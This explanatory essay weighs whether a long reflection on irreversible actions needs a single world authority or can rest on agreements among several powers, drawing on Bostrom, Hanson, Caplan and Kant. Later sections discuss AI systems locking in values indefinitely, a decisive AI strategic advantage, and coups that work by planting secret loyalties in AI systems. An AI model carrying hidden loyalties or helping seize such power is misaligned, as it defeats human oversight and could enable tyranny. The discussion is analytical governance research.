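# Whether humanity-wide restraint needs a single world authority or can rest on agreements among several powers

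## The question and its terms

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity holds off from irreversible actions while it works out what is of value. An action is irreversible if later generations could not feasibly undo it. The usual example is launching self-replicating probes to other galaxies. Nothing sent later could overtake a probe already moving at close to the speed of light, and a probe that copied itself on arrival could hold a galaxy before anyone else got there. Another example is handing permanent control of the Earth to one ruler, or to an AI system with fixed goals. Apart from the ethical question of whether such a wait is worthwhile, opinions divide over whether enforcing it would require one world authority or whether several independent powers could do it between them.

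Restraint here means that every actor able to take an irreversible action refrains from it, by choice or because somebody prevents it. Requiring every actor to comply makes the problem unusual. A climate agreement still does some good if one emitter in ten cheats, but a moratorium on settling other galaxies may collapse after a single violation, because the violator keeps whatever it reaches and everyone else then has a reason to launch before the rest is gone. The damage from one defection depends on the action. A probe sent to one distant galaxy would take a small fraction of what is out there, whereas a faction that permanently fixed the Earth's values would end the reflection.

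Nobody can do either of these things today. How many actors could do so later depends on the technology, and some writers expect AI to make it possible sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, starts from the prospect of a century of progress within a decade. The challenges it lists include mechanisms that concentrate power, the governance of space, and value lock-in, in which some values become practically impossible to change. William MacAskill, the philosopher who named the long reflection, gave a reason to expect few capable actors in a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He said a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work humans can, could put a huge amount of power in very few hands,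 though he thought such a leap relatively unlikely. Space matters because, as *How to make the future better* points out, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and how people first divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

### The long reflection and its length

The best-known statement of the idea is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low, and only then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants. He allows this period of deliberation to end without certainty, since people who cannot reach complete agreement in ethics could at least work out how much agreement is enough.

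MacAskill described the same two stages in the Future of Life Institute interview, and added that society should keep as many options open as possible. He said it would be reckless, even for someone who believes in moral truth, to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because this would close the options that the wait is meant to protect. His more recent essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), treats the long reflection as one proposal among several for a good intermediate state of society, one "on track for a near-best future".

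Proposals for the length of the long reflection run from weeks to millions of years. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry from the effective altruism community, collects the longer ones: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and a million years "or something" from MacAskill. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote of hundreds or thousands of years. The short proposals all rely on AI. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thinking might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000, and calls this compressed version "deep reflection". Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) reports that people in unpublished discussions take seriously a reflection of just weeks.

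The expansion of the universe gives humanity little reason to hurry. It carries galaxies out of reach every year, but Ord calculates in *The Precipice* that the annual loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever reach. The longer restraint must last, however, the harder it is to enforce. Suppose an arrangement has the same small chance of collapse each year, regardless of what happened the year before. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting T years, that yearly chance can be no higher than 1 − 0.9^(1/T), or roughly 0.105 divided by T.

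| Length | Who suggests it | Highest yearly chance of collapse | Share of reachable resources lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | *For A Deep Reflection* ("a few years") | 1 in 48 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 300 years | Ord ("centuries") | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 17 million |
| 10,000 years | Early discussion, according to Aldred | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | MacAskill in 2018 | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |

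An arrangement with a 2% yearly chance of collapse would probably last five years, but it would have no realistic chance of lasting 10,000. A constant risk is a simplification, since institutions can grow stronger or weaker with age. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. Aldred makes this point about the reflection, much of which very fast AI systems would do, but it seems to apply to enforcement as well. If AI can do a thousand years of moral philosophy in three, it can presumably also do a good deal of weapons research and strategic planning in that time, and the enforcer would have to keep up. A short reflection is easier to police than a long one, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

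### What counts as a singleton

The usual name for a single world authority in this literature is "singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in this sense, defined it in a short note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

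Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied onto a computer and then enhanced until it dominated the world. He also gives cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those cultures together with their values would count as an "agency" in his broad sense.

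A moral code could also create a singleton. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it, and if they can monitor one another and enforce compliance, holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

World government in the ordinary sense, a political institution with final authority over all states, is only one of many types of singleton on Bostrom's definition. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom writes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and he bases his case for having one on that ability.

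If Bostrom's moral code counts as a singleton, a treaty among several powers may count as one too, which complicates the debate. Suppose the major powers sign a treaty against launching probes. They inspect one another's launch sites, trade only with fellow members, and jointly destroy any probe that leaves without permission. Outsiders find that they benefit from joining. If inspection and interception never fail, and no member can build up the means to break free, the treaty works as Bostrom's code does, and the signatories and their rules together look like a singleton. This is an inference, since Bostrom does not discuss treaties in the note. His second power gives some room to resist it, because a treaty about probes does not cover taxation, though it does settle who may take territory beyond the Earth. The treaty's narrow remit does not disqualify it, because Bostrom also allows for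 a machine singleton that only enforces a few background conditions and that its inhabitants hardly notice.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does. It reserves the term for the case in which one self-improving AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, defined as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. If international treaties halt AI development before that happens, the paper calls the outcome "multipolar", the usual word for an order of several independent powers, none of which can dictate to the rest. A perfectly enforced treaty could therefore be a singleton by Bostrom's definition and a multipolar order by this one.

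Part of the dispute is therefore about what "singleton" means. If the word covers any arrangement that reliably restrains everyone, then the claim that restraint requires a singleton is nearly true by definition, and someone who prefers treaties can accept it without changing their position.

### What the dispute is about

A substantive disagreement remains, and three questions bring it out.

A world state and a treaty differ in whether a power can opt out. No region may leave a world state, and none has the army to try. A treaty member that keeps its own forces and industry can withdraw and face the consequences. Advocates of a single authority worry about this freedom because one exit may be enough to end the restraint. Their opponents value it as protection against an authority that goes wrong.

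Enforcement requires someone to judge that a violation has occurred and to order a response. A single agency can do both. When several powers share the decision, each may doubt the evidence, hope that another will take on the burden, or protect an ally. But sharing the decision also makes it harder for anyone to use enforcement as a pretext for other aims.

Enforcers differ in whether anyone can replace them. Bostrom counts both a democratic republic and a dictatorship as singletons, but citizens can vote out only the republic's government. If the enforcer is a dominant state, its own voters may be able to remove its leaders, but the rest of the world cannot.

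Six kinds of arrangement can be ranked from the most centralised to the least. In the table, a hegemon is a power strong enough to make and enforce rules for others without governing them. Polycentric governance is rule by many overlapping authorities, each partly independent and none supreme.

| Arrangement | Can a power opt out? | Who decides on enforcement? | Can anyone replace the enforcer? |
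|---|---|---|---|
| World state | No | The central government | Only by its own procedures, if it has any |
| Hegemon | Not from the rules the hegemon enforces | The hegemon | Its own citizens, or a rival that catches up |
| Union of states | Only if the union permits it or cannot stop it | Common bodies in which members vote | The members jointly |
| Treaties with deterrence | Yes, at the risk of retaliation | Each power, alone or with allies | There is no single enforcer; coalitions can re-form |
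| Polycentric governance | From one authority, though hardly from all | Many bodies, each in its own field | Yes, one body at a time |
| Voluntary forbearance | Yes, freely | Nobody | There is none |

These are types, and real schemes would mix them. A union of most states might rely on deterrence against the few that stay outside. *How to make the future better* favours delaying space settlement and mentions both multilateral treaties and decisions by leading countries, especially the United States, that set precedents for the rest. These two routes sit at different points on the scale. The hegemon's row also covers a wide range, because a dominant power might interfere a great deal or very little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda whose topics include the long reflection, lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries would keep the world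 stable, and gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example of such intervention.

### What any arrangement must deliver

Whatever its place on the scale, an arrangement has to pass three tests: coverage, endurance and a way to end.

Coverage means reaching every actor capable of an irreversible step. That includes companies and individuals once the technology is cheap enough, and *For A Deep Reflection* states that private actors should not transform the universe through their own unplanned decisions. It also includes anyone who has already left the Earth. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill called a well-orchestrated reflection "very unlikely". He assumed by default that many nations and billions of people would not coordinate so carefully, though he cited the eradication of smallpox as a success of international cooperation. He also thought that agreement among the political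 leaders of the United States, China and Russia alone would be very promising. Whether it would be enough depends on how many others could take such a step without them.

An arrangement endures if it holds for the whole period, through changes of government, shifts in relative power and new inventions. As the table of lengths shows, an arrangement might last through a reflection of five years but fall far short for one of 10,000.

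The wait is supposed to lead to a decision, so someone must also be able to declare it over and lift the restrictions, but no impatient faction should be able to do so early. The decision may then need to be enforced. MacAskill suggested in the same interview that humanity might divide the universe into ten billion equal shares, one for each person, and let the owners trade. He noted that it was an open question whether anyone could enforce such a division into the far future.

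Making restraint last can make it hard to end. *Viatopia* lists among the marks of a good intermediate state both that a wide variety of futures remains possible and that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". An authority that nobody could overturn would last as long as people wanted and perhaps longer, since Bostrom observes that a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed. The EA Forum Wiki records a related objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, critics of the long reflection, that making the world safe enough for one would require large, irreversible decisions about issues such as global governance. On that view, the choice of an enforcer may be one of the decisions that the wait was meant to postpone.

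## The case that only a single world agency could hold everyone back

A power that holds back while its rivals press ahead may lose the competition, and with it any say over what happens next. Advocates of a single world agency expect restraint among several powers to usually fail for this reason, even if most of them sincerely want to wait. Bostrom has made the fullest case for that view.

### Bostrom's four coordination problems

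In his note on singletons, Bostrom lists four problems that "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top. One is arms races, which are costly even without war and could end in extinction if states build weapons more powerful than today's. Another is a race to colonise space, in which the rush to claim resources could use them up.

The list also includes extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough. A state, an elite group or one person might gain a decisive lead, for example by building superintelligent AI, and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. The winner might then become a singleton anyway, but Bostrom thinks a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly. A commenter on the EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that very fast growth on Earth would give one actor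 a decisive strategic advantage before anyone went to space.

The remaining problem is undesirable evolution, which Bostrom discusses at length in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers and who buy more and more of their abilities from specialised software, because this is more efficient than thinking for themselves. Eventually no conscious beings may be left. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but art, play and friendship disappear because they bring no economic advantage. Nobody chooses either outcome, but those who keep their hobbies lose ground to those who do not.

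One country could tax or ban the harmful practices within its borders. But unless its policy also maximised its output, Bostrom argues, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", between countries, and those more focused on output would outgrow it. A country that expected this might drop the policy before anyone overtook it. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep such a policy indefinitely. Bostrom's argument is conditional, since he sees no strong reason to believe or to deny that evolution left alone would favour the harmful practices. But the same reasoning applies to a long wait if waiting slows a power's growth.

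### Hanson's model of a colonisation race

Bostrom took the idea of a ruinous space race from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson asked what kind of colonist would lead a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. In Hanson's model, probes called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars and grow into colonies, which later launch seeds of their own. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever reaches one first keeps it. Colonists differ in what they value, colonies choose their own strategies, and the process runs for many generations.

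Suppose two groups set out together, both travelling in hops of 100 light-years at half the speed of light, so each hop takes 200 years. One group spends 800 years at each stop building a civilisation. The other stays for 300 years, uses whatever it can exploit quickly, and leaves. Including stops, the patient group advances at a tenth of the speed of light and its rival at a fifth. After 100,000 years the rival is 20,000 light-years out and the patient group only 10,000. At every stop, the patient group has found that the rival had already taken the best stars.

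To find the fastest pace that colonists can sustain, Hanson calculates how many of a colony's seeds should reach the next stop:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time between their foundings, and v is the speed of a seed in flight, so T − x/v is the time a colony waits before launching seeds. R is the resources the colony has built up by then, minus those used for its launch facilities. C is the resources needed for one more seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip. A longer wait raises R but slows the advance. A faster or tougher seed takes more resources.

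Suppose colonists at the front were multiplying, with G above 1. Some of them could leave slightly earlier or fly slightly farther, still keep up their numbers, and pull ahead to become the new front. This continues until no surplus is left to trade for speed. Colonists at the front therefore make their speed, x/T, as large as they can while keeping G at 1, which means that on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony.

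Colonists would use extreme amounts of resources to help their seeds survive the flight. If the risk per light-year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion would survive, it is worth using up to a million times as many resources per seed to make seeds twice as hard to destroy. Colonists who fall behind use their resources trying to catch up, and few stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a group that waits is left behind the front and faster groups still use whatever they can reach.

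In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that a strong and stable central government could prevent the race and keep colonisation slow if it ensured that all colonists had nearly the same personality and worked to stop any deviation. It would have to act while the economy near the Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, because later and richer expeditions can then overrun anyone who leaves without permission. As that growth slows, reprisals become harder, and colonists far enough ahead are effectively independent.

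The 1998 model also implies that colonists who want to stay at the front should not leave in earnest until growth at home begins to slow. Together, the two results suggest that a wait would be harder to enforce, because the best time for a defector to leave is about when the centre starts to lose its power to respond.

Hanson's model is weaker evidence for a singleton than Bostrom suggests when he writes that it predicts a race unless a singleton exists. Hanson assumed that nobody enforces claims to empty stars, and he left property rights and coordination among colonies for later work. If several powers enforced such claims by treaty, the assumption would no longer hold, just as it wouldn't under a world government. Hanson also claimed only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions, taken together, would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

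Travel distance also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes travelling much farther would go through few generations, and competition might favour other strategies. Powers could still choose to race to arrive first, but selection would no longer force the winners to spend everything on speed.

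### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the argument from space to dangerous technology in general. It describes today's world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make a strongly disapproved act virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
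- Motives vary widely. Many actors are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world has sufficiently left this condition. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

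Launching probes to other galaxies need not kill anyone, so it would not count as devastation, but the same three features would make it hard to stop. As long as only states could launch, the problem would be their incentives, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, where the side that attacks first survives and the other does not. If launches became cheap, the problem would be more like his "easy nukes" scenario, in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Every state would then have to police its own people almost perfectly, and some authority would have to deal with any state that refused.

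Another of Bostrom's thought experiments shows how rivalry can prevent a delay that everyone would prefer. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might go ahead, and Bostrom thinks they might have tested the bomb for that reason.

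Bostrom's main historical example is the Cold War. Both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear annihilation, yet the number of warheads peaked at about 70,000. Eliminating most of them would have reduced the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He attributes this to the lack of an authority that could enforce a treaty and make the parties compromise. The example supports his claim about disarmament better than it would support a claim that rivals always use the weapons they have, since nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

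The argument does not require a world state. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

### The weakest link

If one defection can end the restraint, each additional independent power adds another way for it to fail. Suppose each of n powers has a yearly probability p of a fatal defection, meaning one that nobody stops or reverses. If the risks are independent and constant, restraint lasts T years with probability (1 − p)^(nT). The figures in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured p.

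| Arrangement | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, 0.1% yearly risk | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Ten powers, 0.1% each | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Ten powers, 0.1% each, but the others stop nine attempts in ten | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| One agency, 1% yearly risk | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

If ten powers are each 99.9% reliable every year, there is almost no chance that all of them will hold back for a millennium, because 0.999^10,000 is about 0.00005. For a 90% chance, each power's yearly risk of failure could be no higher than about 1 in 95,000, while a single agency's could be as high as 1 in 9,500. Over ten years the difference is much smaller. At 99.9% yearly reliability, ten powers would have a 90% chance of holding back throughout and a single agency would have a 99% chance. The argument is therefore much weaker if AI can make the period of reflection short.

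The number of actors could also grow enormously once space settlement begins. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems drifting apart culturally, and calls it a "statistical inevitability" that some will go badly wrong. It proposes putting a superintelligent enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. All the enforcers would apply one narrow code, and each would prevent violations on the spot, because news of a crime might take millions of years to reach the next galaxy. Together they would probably form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although it would have no central seat of government.

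The arithmetic is sound, but several of its assumptions favour the single agency. Defections are unlikely to be independent. A new launch technology might tempt all ten powers in the same year, and when defections cluster, more years pass without any. If all ten powers defected in exactly the same years, they would be as reliable as one, with a 0.37 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Rivalry, however, can make several powers less reliable by raising p, as in the atomic bomb example, where one side acts because it fears the other. An agency without rivals would not have that motive.

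Uncertainty about p also narrows the gap. Suppose the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%, and is the same for a single agency as for each of the ten powers. The ten powers then have about a 45% chance of lasting 1,000 years, against 68% for the agency. Most of the ten powers' chance comes from the possibility that the risk of defection is only 0.001% a year.

The other powers could also stop or reverse many attempts. A power preparing to launch would need factories, fuel and time, so its neighbours might notice. If its neighbours stopped nine attempts in ten, the ten powers would do as well as the single agency in the first row. How long they could keep doing so is uncertain, because Hanson's point about slowing growth applies to a group of powers as much as to a central government.

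The most questionable assumption is that a single agency would fail no more often than any one power. The agency would have to control everyone the ten powers had controlled, including every company and faction that wanted to launch. If that made it ten times as likely as one power to fail in a given year, its advantage would disappear, as the last row of the table shows. Forethought finds a similar difficulty in its own proposal. If all the enforcers were identical, one bug could affect them all, but using more designs would raise the chance that at least one was flawed.

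### Other ways out of competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi questions whether a single authority is the only remedy for an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, and the larger farming populations tended to win fights over territory.

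According to Assadi, any of three conditions could in principle prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere undesirable. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central government. A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors without losing control of its own affairs. An evolutionary future is hard to avoid if all three are missing, which gives a lower bound on its probability:

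P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each of these a probability of one half has to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To defend the claim that only a world government would work, one has to argue that the other two conditions can't be met or wouldn't be enough.

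Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of coordination without a government. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and monitored and enforced the rules themselves. The international example is the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases show that cooperation does not always need a ruler. But a fisher who cheats takes part of one day's catch, and the others can respond the next morning, whereas an intergalactic probe may be impossible to call back.

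A defensive advantage protects what a power already holds, but restraint must also cover stars that nobody holds yet. In Hanson's 2008 scenario, settled oases are easy to defend, but colonists still race for the empty ones because whoever arrives first can expect to keep them.

World government has uncertainties of its own. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one that lasted a million years would govern for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. Assadi also concedes that the line between world government and strong coordination may be blurred. For example, the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, could count as one state or as many.

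Bostrom counts "a stable alliance of leading powers" as a possible singleton, so when he claims that only a singleton could control evolution, he is ruling out looser alliances, which members can leave at will or outsiders can outgrow.

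## The case against creating such an agency

One can believe that only a single world agency could hold everyone back and still think nobody should build one. Hanson, whose model of a colonisation race supports the case for an agency, takes roughly this view. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he rejected the wait itself, largely because of what enforcing it would involve.

### Hanson's objection

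According to Hanson, societies normally change through many small choices that tend in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so broad and deep that reversing them would cost an enormous amount. Nobody decided all at once to build cities around cars, for example, but rebuilding those cities without them would now take decades. If "irreversible" covers everything that is impractical to undo, a ban on irreversible change would affect most of ordinary life. Hanson argues that preventing such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government".

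Hanson also expects that after generations in a society that allowed only the changes needed for philosophical discussion, many people would come to think a static world was right, or even ideal. If ending the wait took a strong consensus, a small group could block the ending, and the regime might continue forever. He would prefer an unregulated economy of human minds copied onto computers. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related worry, that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress, both of which the wait relies on.

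Supporters of the wait can reply by narrowing the ban to launching self-replicating probes and giving anyone permanent control of the Earth. People would remain free to change their cities, languages and religions. Hanson allows that the world might manage to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. But he points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, since enough money and coordination could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Somebody would therefore have to decide which changes are too hard to reverse, and an agency with that job could keep adding to the list of banned changes. A narrow ban answers most of Hanson's complaint about everyday life, but it may still need intrusive enforcement if probes become cheap enough for small groups to launch.

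### What rivals do for people under a bad government

Bostrom describes both advantages and drawbacks of a singleton. When one state goes bad, other states limit the damage. They may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may gradually reach those who stay. More successful societies also give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because there would be no other states.

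Immanuel Kant gave an earlier version of this warning in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace". He preferred a world of separate states, despite the danger of war, to one power ruling them all. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. Either stage could ruin a long reflection, because a despot could fix humanity's values for good and nobody could stop a launch under anarchy. Modern communications have made distance less of a problem for governments on Earth, but Kant's point would apply again in space, where an order takes years to reach another star.

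According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Kant condemned universal monarchy because it would undermine individual freedom, but his ultimate ideal was still a world republic of free and equal individuals.

The economist Bryan Caplan examines how rivals check tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and Caplan asks why the main ones did not last. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions starved. Those regimes changed under successors such as Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev, who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

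Caplan thinks these successors moderated their policies mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could close its borders to prevent such comparisons, but it would then learn little from other countries and fall behind, until those countries could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it.

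Caplan argues that totalitarianism would also be more stable in a world split among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because officials in each would see the same poverty everywhere. A multipolar order can therefore safeguard against tyranny only if some of the powers are free.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, though he described his figures as guesswork. His estimate rose to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and dropped to 0.1% if the number did not fall. These figures imply that he gave unification at most a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% accounts for the full 5%.

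The gap between 25% and 0.1% overstates the benefit of refusing to create a world government. The lower figure assumes that the number of countries never falls, but that refusal would not rule out Bostrom's scenario, in which one state dominates the rest after a technological breakthrough. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become. He also doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the others.

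The historical evidence is also limited. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as essentially one data point. In a 2008 Econlib post, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global threats would end in totalitarianism.

The risk also depends on how long the agency lasts. If the world unified tomorrow and the 25% risk were spread evenly over the next 1,000 years, the chance of a totalitarian takeover would be about 8% over 300 years but only about 0.14% over five. The second figure is probably too low, because a new and untested government might be in most danger in its early years. Even so, a short wait would be much less risky than a long one, provided the agency stepped down at the end.

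### How AI could make an institution last

Most regimes have had to rely on people who age, disagree and die. Caplan worried more about technologies that could change this than about better surveillance. They included brain scans that could expose secret sceptics inside the ruling party, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He did not expect better surveillance to make much difference, because police terror already worked well enough and the sceptics inside the party were the greater danger to a totalitarian regime.

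AI could remove the problem of succession, since AI systems would not grow old. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution could store its goals digitally, including in AI systems that understood them. When an unfamiliar question came up, it could restart an original copy of one of these systems and ask what the goals required. It could also staff itself with copies of AI systems it had already tested, and reset any whose values had drifted.

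Error correction would protect the stored values. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies and compares them once a year, replacing any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted during the year, the chance that six or more fail together is

C(11,6) × 0.01^6 × 0.99^5 + … ≈ 4.4 × 10^−10

C(11,6) is the number of ways to choose six copies from 11, and the dots stand for the much smaller chances that seven or more fail. The total probability is less than one in two billion a year. With a single copy and no repairs, the values would probably not survive a century. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it doesn't account for a mistake in the original or an attack that reaches all the copies at once.

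The argument concerns what would be possible under two demanding conditions. Developers would have to know how to make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals, and the institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. A singleton would meet the second condition by definition.

*What is lock-in?* cites Riedel's definition, under which an AGI singleton whose values never change has locked those values in. An AI agency that permanently enforced the wait would meet that definition, even if it was created to prevent lock-in. How bad this would be depends on what the agency preserved. A rule that nobody may launch probes until two-thirds of humanity agrees would fix a procedure but leave the decision open. An official philosophy, or a ban with no way to lift it, would settle much more.

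### Capture from within

A singleton would still have factions inside it. Regions, political parties, security services and the companies that maintain its computers might all want more control. Any of them could rule the world by taking over the agency, and unlike a general who seizes one country, they would have no outside powers to deal with.

AI may make the agency easier to capture. *Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways in which an AI-enabled coup could lead to totalitarian rule. One is to give AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden objectives that favour a particular person or group. Another is to make them openly loyal to a leader. Coups have usually depended on willing soldiers and officials, but AI systems might do most of their work. Auditors could look for secret loyalties before the agency used a system, but they might miss some.

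Bostrom responds to worries about concentrated power by arguing that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it should do. A good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies so that they could learn from each other.

Kant offers a way to design the internal checks. He wrote that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent, by arranging their selfish aims so that each held the others back. In an agency that enforced a wait, one body might judge violations, a second operate the weapons that intercept probes, and a third control the money. If a plot had to capture five such bodies, and had an independent 10% chance of capturing each over a century, its chance of success would be one in 100,000. But if all five used AI systems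 with the same hidden loyalty, the chance could be one in ten. Dividing the agency's powers would therefore protect people only if the bodies also used separate technology.

Internal diversity is still weaker protection than having independent states. A province with its own laws but no means of defence keeps those laws only as long as the central government allows it. Kant also thought that pressure from neighbouring peoples helped force a people to form a state and accept common laws, and a world state would have no neighbours to exert that pressure.

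### The danger of war

Bostrom lists as one drawback of a singleton the risk that a nation or group might try to create one by force while its opponents still had significant power. Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised a similar objection in the eighteenth century to the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation with an army to enforce its decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rousseau thought that only a revolution could create the federation, and that the federation might do more immediate harm than it would prevent for ages. Powers that expected to lose their independence might fight while they still could, and resistance to an established world tyranny might lead to repeated civil wars.

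Unification by consent would be safer. Caplan cites the European Union, whose members had moved "perhaps half-way to regional government" without conquest, and he thought a world government might emerge the same way over a few centuries. That could be too slow if AI makes irreversible actions possible within decades. Refusing to unify also has risks, and Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and dangerous.

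### Can the enforcer be made to stop?

An expiry date could limit many of these dangers. The charter might end the agency's authority after 50 years unless certain bodies renewed it. The coalition proposed by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar is also meant to be temporary.

Whether the wait ends or continues by default could matter a great deal. Suppose five independent bodies vote, and each has an 80% chance of wanting to continue. If all five must agree to renew the agency's powers, they renew them with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. If all five must agree to end the wait, they end it with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. An automatic expiry therefore largely answers Hanson's worry about vetoes. But it also lets one impatient body end the wait early, which an arrangement for restraint is supposed to prevent. Requiring only a majority would reduce both problems, though a faction would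 then need to capture only three bodies to control the outcome.

The date is hard to choose because nobody knows how long the thinking will take. The charter could allow renewal for as long as people were changing their minds in response to new arguments, but an agency that wanted to stay in power could then prolong debates or manipulate what people heard. It could also point to a new danger and claim that this was the wrong time to stop.

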